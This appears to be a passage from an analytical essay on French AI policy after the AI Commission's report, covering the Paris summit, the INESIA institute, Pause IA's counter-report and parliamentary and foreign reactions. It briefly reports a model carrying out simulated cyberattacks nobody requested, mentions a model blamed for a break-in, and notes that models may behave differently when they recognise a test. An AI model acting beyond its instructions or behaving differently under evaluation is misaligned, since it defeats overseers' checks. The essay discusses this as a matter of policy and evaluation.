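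*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a note from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, recommended nearly the opposite. It proposed a single authority whose main job would be to rigorously evaluate the performance and risks of state-of-the-art AI, beginning with an evaluation centre in 2024. It warned that France was already behind the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, which had all announced safety institutes in late 2023.

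The Commission budgeted €15 million over five years for its evaluation plan, less than the €20 million it budgeted for training creative professions in AI.

### Whether such a network could see the danger

If a hospital, a bank and an employer all buy products built on the same general-purpose model, one authority checks the diagnoses, another the lending decisions and a third the treatment of job applicants. All three products could pass without anyone checking whether the model could break into computers or deceive the people supervising it. No sector authority has a particular reason to ask those questions, because they are about the model itself.

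In section 1.2 the Commission had called it "essential for our country" to have this capacity itself. That weakens a reply it could otherwise reasonably have made, that the European AI Office, the main body for applying the Act, would deal with the most powerful general-purpose models. Checks before sale also miss any model that a laboratory uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

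Even a red team that tested for the right danger could miss it. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that 100 test runs will never show it (0.999¹⁰⁰). Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is doubtful for a system capable enough to recognise a test. The Commission acknowledged part of this difficulty. It called red teaming very promising but noted that experts did not agree on what would make it effective and exhaustive.

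Evaluation can still produce the kind of warning the Commission hoped for in section 1.2. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out simulated attacks that nobody had requested. The institute is a central body and had access to the model before its release.

The Commission's plan came closest to addressing AI that acts without human orders when it recommended developing ways to detect cyberattacks "from AI models or with AI models". An attack from a model could include one that no person had ordered, but the Commission did not expand on the phrase.

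### The Paris summit

Bouverot organised the summit as President Macron's special envoy. France and India co-chaired it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and representatives of more than 100 countries attended. Its five themes included trustworthy AI and global governance.

Five days earlier Bouverot had explained her plans to members of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She said the aim since Bletchley Park had been to make the subject more concrete, with examples of AI in health, industry, climate and education. Another aim was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She announced a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition for sustainable AI. She also said the more people understood and tried AI, the more they would see it as a practical tool and not as science fiction.

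The World AI Organization did not appear. The main results are in Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by France's court of auditors. Its list is incomplete, but the auditors would hardly have left out a new international organisation with the power to make binding rules. Several of the Commission's other ideas for the summit fared better:

| The Commission's proposal | Nearest result of the summit |
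|---|---|
| World AI Organization | A declaration by about 60 countries, and a statement on governance by the two chairs |
| International fund of €500 million a year | Current AI, a foundation with an initial €400 million |
| International project on AI and employment | A pledge on trustworthy AI at work |
| 1% of computing power for developing countries | None listed |

The idea of the fund changed little. At the February hearing, the committee's chair said that Bouverot had spoken of €2.5 billion over five years for the foundation, which is €500 million a year. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, put the initial sum at €400 million on 18 March, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). That is 16% of the €2.5 billion.

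Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the declaration. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the March hearing, said this had somewhat weakened it. She thought the Americans wanted to keep their lead no matter what and the British wanted to keep room to advance. Chappaz called the summit an immense success. She said its aim had been to build real global governance of AI, and that France still hoped to win the British over.

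Chappaz had some reason for optimism, since sixty countries is a large number for a declaration on a new technology. But the United States, home to most of the companies making the best models, would not sign even a declaration, so it was very unlikely to accept binding standards. Other countries could still have made common standards a condition of selling AI in their markets, much as the European Union does, but this would have had little effect on what an American laboratory did with a model before selling it.

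The Commission had complained of too many scattered initiatives, but the Paris summit added a foundation, a coalition, a charter, a partnership and an observatory of AI's energy use.

### INESIA

France created a safety institute, although the Commission had advised against a single office. The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit. Its purpose is to protect national security in AI and to build the public trust that wider use of AI requires, according to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and a member of the institute.

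INESIA is closer to the network the Commission wanted than to a central office. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its task as bringing together the main existing national specialists. Besides LNE, these are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital research institute Inria, and PEReN, an expert team that helps regulators examine online platforms. The government's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate run INESIA jointly. It is not a separate legal entity, as the Cour des comptes noted, so one of its members or sponsors would have to sign any agreement for access to a company's unreleased model.

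*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government press kit from the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, calls INESIA a first in Europe, which is true only if Britain is excluded. The auditors made the more careful claim that France was the only European Union country in the international network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Bletchley summit.

LNE, one of the members, had been testing AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. For the Paris summit, ANSSI worked with the other three members and further public bodies on an analysis of cyber risks, which it presented on 7 February. The analysis covered the attacks that AI systems face and recommended more secure ways to build and install them. This work is useful, but it is about protecting AI systems, whereas people who fear a loss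 of control worry about what the systems themselves might do.

The government had planned €36 million for evaluating models and making them secure, more than twice what the Commission had asked for. The Cour des comptes reported that by 30 June 2025 the government had committed none of this money and had not yet chosen an organisation to manage it. The auditors counted this programme among seven for trustworthy, energy-saving and embedded AI, worth €221 million in total. The government had committed the full budgets of the other six.

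This comparison is a little unfair to INESIA, which was five months old, while most of the other programmes dated from 2021 to 2023. Its members also have their own staff and budgets, so a zero in the auditors' table doesn't mean nobody was working. But five months is a long time in this field. On recent estimates, the length of task that AI can complete more than doubles in that time.

### The auditors' priorities and the events of 2026

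In November 2025 the Cour des comptes told the government to put INESIA and the promises from the Paris summit into effect. It also wanted an international strategy to keep France's influence over evaluation, safety and technical standards. These points take up about a page. The auditors considered five challenges critical and neglected: training, companies' use of AI, data, chips, and AI in public services.

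The auditors did mention graver dangers, listing new nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the criminal uses of AI that the state has to fight. They also wanted French researchers to anticipate the spread of AI agents, which they described as systems that can reach a goal with limited supervision. But they treated agents as a technological breakthrough that France should not miss, and did not ask who would stop an agent that pursued the wrong goal. Like the Commission, they worried mainly that France would fall behind.

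The government's spending followed similar priorities. The auditors noted that the government had rejected the Commission's proposal for a €10 billion investment fund but had promised AI companies the same sum by 2029 through Bpifrance, the public investment bank.

The European Union also delayed the rules that were supposed to create much of the demand for evaluation. The Commission had expected technical standards to be ready when the AI Act took effect in 2026. In July of that year, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, companies have less reason to pay for assessments.

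The most direct test of French vigilance came in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, responded in April with a short note, *IA et cybersécurité* (2026). The council observed that reactions had ranged from panic to denial, and offered some first thoughts on AI and cybersecurity, starting with the long-running contest between attackers and defenders.

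The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique described the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos in the conditional, which French writers use for claims they have not confirmed. It was right to be careful, since Anthropic was describing its own product. But Mythos was one of the most advanced systems in the world, and the Commission had said two years earlier that France must be able to evaluate such systems for itself. The Conseil's note doesn't prove that France couldn't evaluate Mythos, because ANSSI or another member of INESIA may have tested it and kept the results private, as a security agency often would.

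## How French and foreign commentators answered

The most detailed answer to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission came from Pause IA, a campaign group that wants to halt work on the most powerful AI systems. Its volunteers reviewed the whole report and published *IA : nos craintes pour la France*, a title that contrasts their fears for France with the Commission's ambition. Maxime Fournes led the work, which took about 400 hours. Fourteen experts reviewed the text, though they do not necessarily agree with all of it, and five organisations backed it.

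One member of Pause IA mentioned the project in a comment under *Introduction to French AI Policy* soon after the French elections of July 2024, when the group did not yet have official status. An English draft of the summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, refers to the Paris summit of February 2025 as upcoming, so the group probably wrote it between the summer of 2024 and the start of 2025. The draft has blanks for the numbers of experts and organisations.

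### Seven criticisms

In the draft, Pause IA made seven criticisms of the Commission:

1. It ignored the warnings of most AI experts and gave no reason.
2. It did not anticipate how AI would develop in the short term.
3. It left out the scientific field of AI safety completely.
4. It distorted data and facts to support too optimistic a view.
5. It systematically played down risks, particularly to jobs and cybersecurity.
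6. It did not apply the precautionary principle to possible catastrophes.
7. Its report was less rigorous than similar reports from other countries.

Pause IA blamed most of these faults on conflicts of interest and on the lack of AI safety experts on the Commission. It also noticed that the Commission had confused the extinction statement with the pause letter.

The criticism about AI safety holds up best. The Commission called for evaluating advanced systems and discussed red teams, but much of AI safety is about how to give a very capable system the goals its developers intend, and how to check that it has them. A reader of section 1.2 alone would not learn that this problem exists or that anyone is working on it.

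The claim about experts is weaker, partly because the draft shifts from "a significant portion of AI experts" to "a majority of AI safety experts" and then to the majority of AI experts in general. A significant portion had certainly given warnings. A majority of safety experts probably had too, but people who expect AI to be safe seldom make a career of AI safety, so agreement among safety experts is not very informative.

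Whether most AI experts had warned of catastrophe depends on what counts as a warning. Most of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey saw a risk worth a government's attention, but most also thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. The Commission did acknowledge the warnings at the start of its discussion of fear, but it answered them very briefly.

In the final French text, Pause IA dropped both the phrase about the majority of AI experts and an accusation that the Commission "openly manipulates data". Both changes improved the text, and the reviewers may have asked for them.

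### Jobs, hackers and artists

The accusation of manipulation was about employment. Pause IA complained that the Commission called one approach inconclusive, then two sentences later credited it with showing a positive effect on jobs. It also complained that the Commission cited a study predicting a 30% risk that AI would replace work, then disregarded the study.

This criticism has some merit, because the Commission admitted that companies which adopt AI may grow at the expense of their rivals, yet was still optimistic about employment. But manipulating data means altering it or hiding what doesn't fit, and the Commission published the figure that hurt its case. The 30% seems to come from the study for the International Monetary Fund, which estimated what AI could in principle automate, not what it would automate. A fairer criticism would be that the Commission chose the more comfortable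 of two estimates without explaining why.

Pause IA objected that the Commission had dismissed the cybersecurity risk in two sentences, even though AI already outperformed 88% of human hackers in certain competitions. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because organisers set puzzles they know can be solved and many entrants are students or amateurs. Someone attacking a bank has to find a weakness that may not exist while the bank's staff try to stop them.

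The figure also doesn't address the Commission's argument, which was about the balance between attackers and defenders. Still, OpenAI's later ratings of its own models showed that Pause IA was right to worry about how fast these abilities were growing.

Pause IA was least fair to the Commission on the subject of artists. It quoted the Commission's claim that AI "does not endanger the originality of creation", and wrote that this ignored alarming reports from the artistic world. But it didn't quote the Commission's fear, in the same chapter, that many creators would lose work.

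These examples are all about ordinary risks. They help Pause IA argue that the Commission was too optimistic in general, but they also make the review easier to dismiss. A minister who checked the passage on artists and found it one-sided might stop reading before the passage on AI safety, where Pause IA had a much better case.

### The precautionary principle

The appeal to precaution has more force in France than it would in most countries, because the principle has been part of the French constitution since 2005. When damage is uncertain in the current state of knowledge but could be serious and irreversible, Article 5 of the Charter for the Environment requires the authorities to assess the risk and take proportionate provisional measures without waiting for proof.

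The article on the precautionary principle applies only to the environment, so the Commission had no legal duty to follow it, but its reasoning fits the problem closely. The Commission called the existential threat hypothetical and concluded that it should not dominate policy. Under the precautionary principle, a government facing a hypothetical danger has to find out more and decide what to do in the meantime.

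The Commission could reply that it did roughly what the principle requires. It called for vigilance and the ability to evaluate the most advanced systems, which is a form of risk assessment, and it wanted any response to be proportionate. This reply would be stronger if the Commission's evaluation plan had concentrated on those systems and if it had proposed a provisional measure for the most powerful models.

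A well-known weakness of the precautionary principle is that it can be used against almost any technology, since nearly all of them could conceivably cause a disaster. Refusing a technology can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before a treatment arrives. Anyone who invokes the principle therefore needs to say how plausible a danger must be before it counts. In the draft summary, Pause IA relied on the number of experts who had given warnings, so its appeal to precaution is only as good as its claim about expert opinion. Pause IA needs only a modest version of that claim, because if many competent people think a permanent catastrophe has a chance of several per cent, a government has good reason to investigate, whatever the majority believes.

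### Other countries' reports

Pause IA's draft summary does not name the countries whose reports the group considered more rigorous, or explain how it measured rigour. The comparison depends heavily on which reports and criteria are used. The interim international scientific report on advanced AI described the experts' disagreement about loss of control in some detail, and the Commission's four sentences are thin by comparison. But the international contributors had to summarise the science without recommending policies, while the Commission had six months to produce a national action plan with a cost for each recommendation. The French report would easily rank higher on the quality of its budget.

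The fairest comparison is on a single question, such as how each group handled a risk that experts disagree about. The Commission did poorly by that standard, and its mandate only partly excuses this.

### What Pause IA wanted

Pause IA asked for new members on the Commission, with no conflicts of interest and more varied expertise. It wanted an urgent consultation of AI safety experts, followed by an addendum to the report to cover the risks the Commission had ignored. It also called for an informed public debate on the future of AI in France.

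Despite its name, the group did not include a pause among these demands. All four are about procedure, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could have agreed to them. Leaving out a pause was sensible, because a small group with no official status was not going to persuade the French government to stop an industry it had just decided to fund.

The demand for new members came too late to affect the report, which the Commission had delivered in March 2024 at the end of its six-month term. An addendum would have taken little work, and could have corrected the footnote and described the scientific dispute. Consulting only AI safety specialists for it would have repeated the Commission's mistake in the opposite direction. It would have been better to put the same questions to Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio and print both sets of answers. The government instead turned to preparing the Paris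 summit, with Anne Bouverot in charge.

### A welcome from parliament

Politicians and employers received the report more warmly. When the Commission's two chairs presented it to members of parliament on 26 March 2024, Senator Christine Lavarde said many people had been eagerly awaiting it. The digital group of the Medef, the main French employers' organisation, had discussed the report that morning and taken particular note of how much the Commission wanted to invest, according to the record kept by OPECST, parliament's technology office.

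Members of parliament also asked about money. Alexandre Sabatou asked whether €25 billion of public investment over five years would be enough to compete with the American giants, when OpenAI alone was worth more than €100 billion. Senator David Ros asked who would benefit from the growth, and whether people would receive anything for the data they contributed. In asking these questions, both accepted the Commission's view that France should move fast.

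Senator Sonia de La Provôté came closest to the safety critics, although she was talking about hospitals. She mentioned a report by the national academy of medicine on human supervision of medical AI, and said the Commission seemed to regard protecting patients as a brake. She thought this protection would slow things down less if the authorities prepared early by deciding who was responsible for what and training medical staff. The same argument could apply to the most powerful models. Developers who know what tests a model must pass can design for them from the start, whereas rules written after an accident tend to be hasty and may require expensive changes.

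Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chaired the technology office, told a meeting that he wanted the public to understand AI well enough to avoid fantasies about it. His examples were that AI would cause mass unemployment and replace humans, or that it would be a miracle cure and bring magical growth. He hoped for less science fiction and more action. Philippe Aghion told the same meeting that the Commission had avoided both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism.

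Presenting the report as a middle position between two extremes is attractive, but it does little to show whether the report is right. A position can be moderate because it follows the evidence or because its authors chose two extremes and stood between them. Mass unemployment and miraculous growth are opposite forecasts about the economy, but extinction is a different kind of claim, and exaggerated growth forecasts don't make it less likely.

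### The technology office's own report

Eight months later the technology office published its own study. Both houses of parliament had asked for it in July 2023, two months before the Commission existed, so it wasn't written as a reply. Sabatou and two senators, Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin, filed the full text, *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), with the Sénat on 28 November and the Assemblée nationale the next day. They compared France's strategy with those of nearly 20 other countries and made 18 recommendations, five of them for the Paris summit.

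Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) began the summary of *ChatGPT, et après ?* with a joke on the opening of the *Communist Manifesto*, writing that a spectre is haunting the world and feeding "irrational anxieties" as much as excessive expectations. They did not say which anxieties they meant, and they discussed extinction more neutrally a few pages later, so it would be unfair to read the phrase as their verdict on that risk. They thought AI's strong presence in science fiction explained both the exaggerated hopes and some unjustified fears. That is plausible for the public, but it is a poor explanation of why Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton became worried after working for decades on the methods behind current AI.

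The passage on existential risk is one paragraph long. It describes artificial general intelligence as an uncertain hypothesis with fragile scientific foundations, such as the "scaling laws". These are observed patterns in which a model improves at a predictable rate as its developers add data, computing power and parameters. Nobody knows how far the patterns will hold, so the three members of parliament were right to call this basis fragile. But their failure would rule out only one route to general intelligence, and perhaps only delay it.

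Sabatou and his colleagues then presented one person from each side of the debate. For the worried side they chose Elon Musk, who wants to merge humans with machines so that people can compete with AI. For the other they chose LeCun, who thought current AI was very far from overtaking people because it lacked common sense and real autonomy. Musk is famous, but he is not a researcher, and his remedy is much stranger than anything in the extinction statement. Bengio would have made a better opponent for LeCun. Like the Commission's report, they answered a fear about future AI with a statement about current AI.

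Sabatou and colleagues' own forecast weakens that answer. Earlier in the summary, they listed autonomy as one of the main directions of AI development. They described agents that carry out a series of actions and adapt as they go, and expected them to be particularly useful to companies. If LeCun's reassurance depended on AI having no real autonomy, the industry's push to develop it was a reason to look at the danger again, but they didn't make that connection.

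Parliament's own experts on technology were more cautious than the Commission about AI's effect on growth. They reported that studies of this effect disagreed, and that the French Treasury thought it too early to give figures. They recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and thought the same might prove true of AI. If they were right to distrust growth forecasts, the growth lost by proceeding carefully was also less certain than the Commission had suggested.

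The summary also mentions alignment, as the ethical question of how to ensure that AI respects human values and rights. It suggested sharing good practice, writing rules, strengthening France's technological independence and educating the public. These measures may help people agree on what AI should do. Making a system do it is a separate and difficult engineering problem, since its authors described current models as "black boxes" whose results are hard to explain.

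A speaker presenting the study quoted Marie Curie. The Assemblée nationale's record gives the quotation as "Nothing is to be feared, everything is to be understood", and the speaker added that it was better to understand AI than to fear it. Curie is an unfortunate example, because she died of a blood disease probably caused by her work with radiation. She understood radioactivity better than almost anyone of her time, but its dangers became fully clear only after many people had been exposed to it. Trying to understand AI is still good advice, but it doesn't help people decide how much risk to take while AI systems remain poorly understood.

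### An introduction for readers abroad

*Introduction to French AI Policy* appeared in mid-2024 on LessWrong, an English-language forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Its author lived in France but wrote this criticism of the report mainly for foreigners. The author had noticed that people at international events were puzzled by how dismissive the French government seemed, and wanted to know what this meant for the coming summit.

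The post makes some of the same criticisms as Pause IA. The author thought the Commission treated AI's present abilities as "a fixed point we need to work with". That is too strong for the whole report, which has a section on machines smarter than people, but it fits the chapters on weapons and open models quite well. The author was wrong to say that the Commission dismissed most risks from AI, since it took concentrated power, threats to French culture and the loss of artists' income very seriously. The author correctly identified the Commission's fear of falling behind the United States but missed its main worry about AI itself.

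The author proposed that people concerned about catastrophic risk make their case to French officials. Pause IA believed that the wrong people had written the report, whereas the author thought that hardly anyone had given the commission the other side of the argument. Both could be true, but the second problem is easier to fix. One organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), had begun to make that case. It grew out of EffiSciences, a group that encourages research with a positive impact on society. CeSIA was trying to make the public and policymakers aware of AI's risks, and was developing technical tests for some of them.

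The author also feared that the summit would lose much of its focus on safety. France had renamed it an "AI Action Summit" and given responsibility for security and safety to Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency.

### Reactions to the Paris summit

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University in Washington, welcomed the summit's outcome. Two weeks after it ended, he argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) that its most lasting result was a chance to permanently marginalize concerns about existential risk. His article doesn't mention the Commission's report, but he reached a similar conclusion about extinction for his own reasons.

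He thought governments in 2023 had been embarrassed to endorse fears from science fiction but afraid to reject them. In his view, they therefore adopted the vague term "AI safety", which let them work on practical dangers while keeping people worried about extinction happy. He wanted them to drop the pretence. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had said that the future of AI would not be won "by handwringing about safety", and the final declaration gave priority to innovation.

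Advocates of AI safety were angry about the Paris summit. Stuart Russell said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Max Tegmark, who heads the institute behind the pause letter, complained that the summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley Park, and MacCarthy took his title from this remark. Both men were criticising a summit at which many governments had a say, not reviewing the Commission's report, although the Commission's co-chair had organised the summit.

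MacCarthy and the Commission agree about extinction but disagree about much else:

| Risk | The Commission (2024) | MacCarthy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hypothetical, but calls for vigilance | Far-fetched, and a distraction |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No easier to make than with an online search | A serious new risk, including from people who are not experts |
| Cyberattacks | No permanent change in the balance of power | An unprecedented challenge |
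| Bias | Evaluate products in sensitive fields | Test the underlying model |

Since then, the evidence on whether AI helps beginners make biological weapons has tended to support the Commission, while the evidence on cyberattacks has tended to support MacCarthy. He also had the better idea about where to look for risks, because a fault in a model can affect every product built on it.

His claim that existential risk distracts from real dangers is harder to accept, because his own example counts against it. He praised the British and American safety institutes, which had tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Governments set up those institutes in late 2023, when concern about extinction was at its height, and that concern probably helped get them funded. At least in this case, worry about extinction seems to have led to more work on immediate dangers.

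After the summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute to make clear that it dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and crime. MacCarthy approved. But while studying cybersecurity, which MacCarthy considers a real risk, the institute's testers found that GPT-6 Astra had carried out simulated attacks that nobody had asked for. This was a small example of the kind of behaviour that makes people worry about loss of control. A government that tried to fund research on only one of these dangers would have trouble separating it from the other.

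### Later answers

The Commission's work was over by the time Pause IA finished its review, leaving individual members to answer such criticism. Neither Bouverot's remarks to parliament in 2025 nor Arthur Mensch's complaint about distraction tactics a year later addressed Pause IA's specific criticisms. Mensch was attacking the motives of American companies, which Pause IA, a group of French volunteers, doesn't share.

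The technology office returned to AI with a hearing in April 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, it opened with an admission that the advances were extraordinary and sometimes dizzying. The fears raised at the start were about jobs, the environment and the use of copyrighted works to train models. Loss of control came up later.
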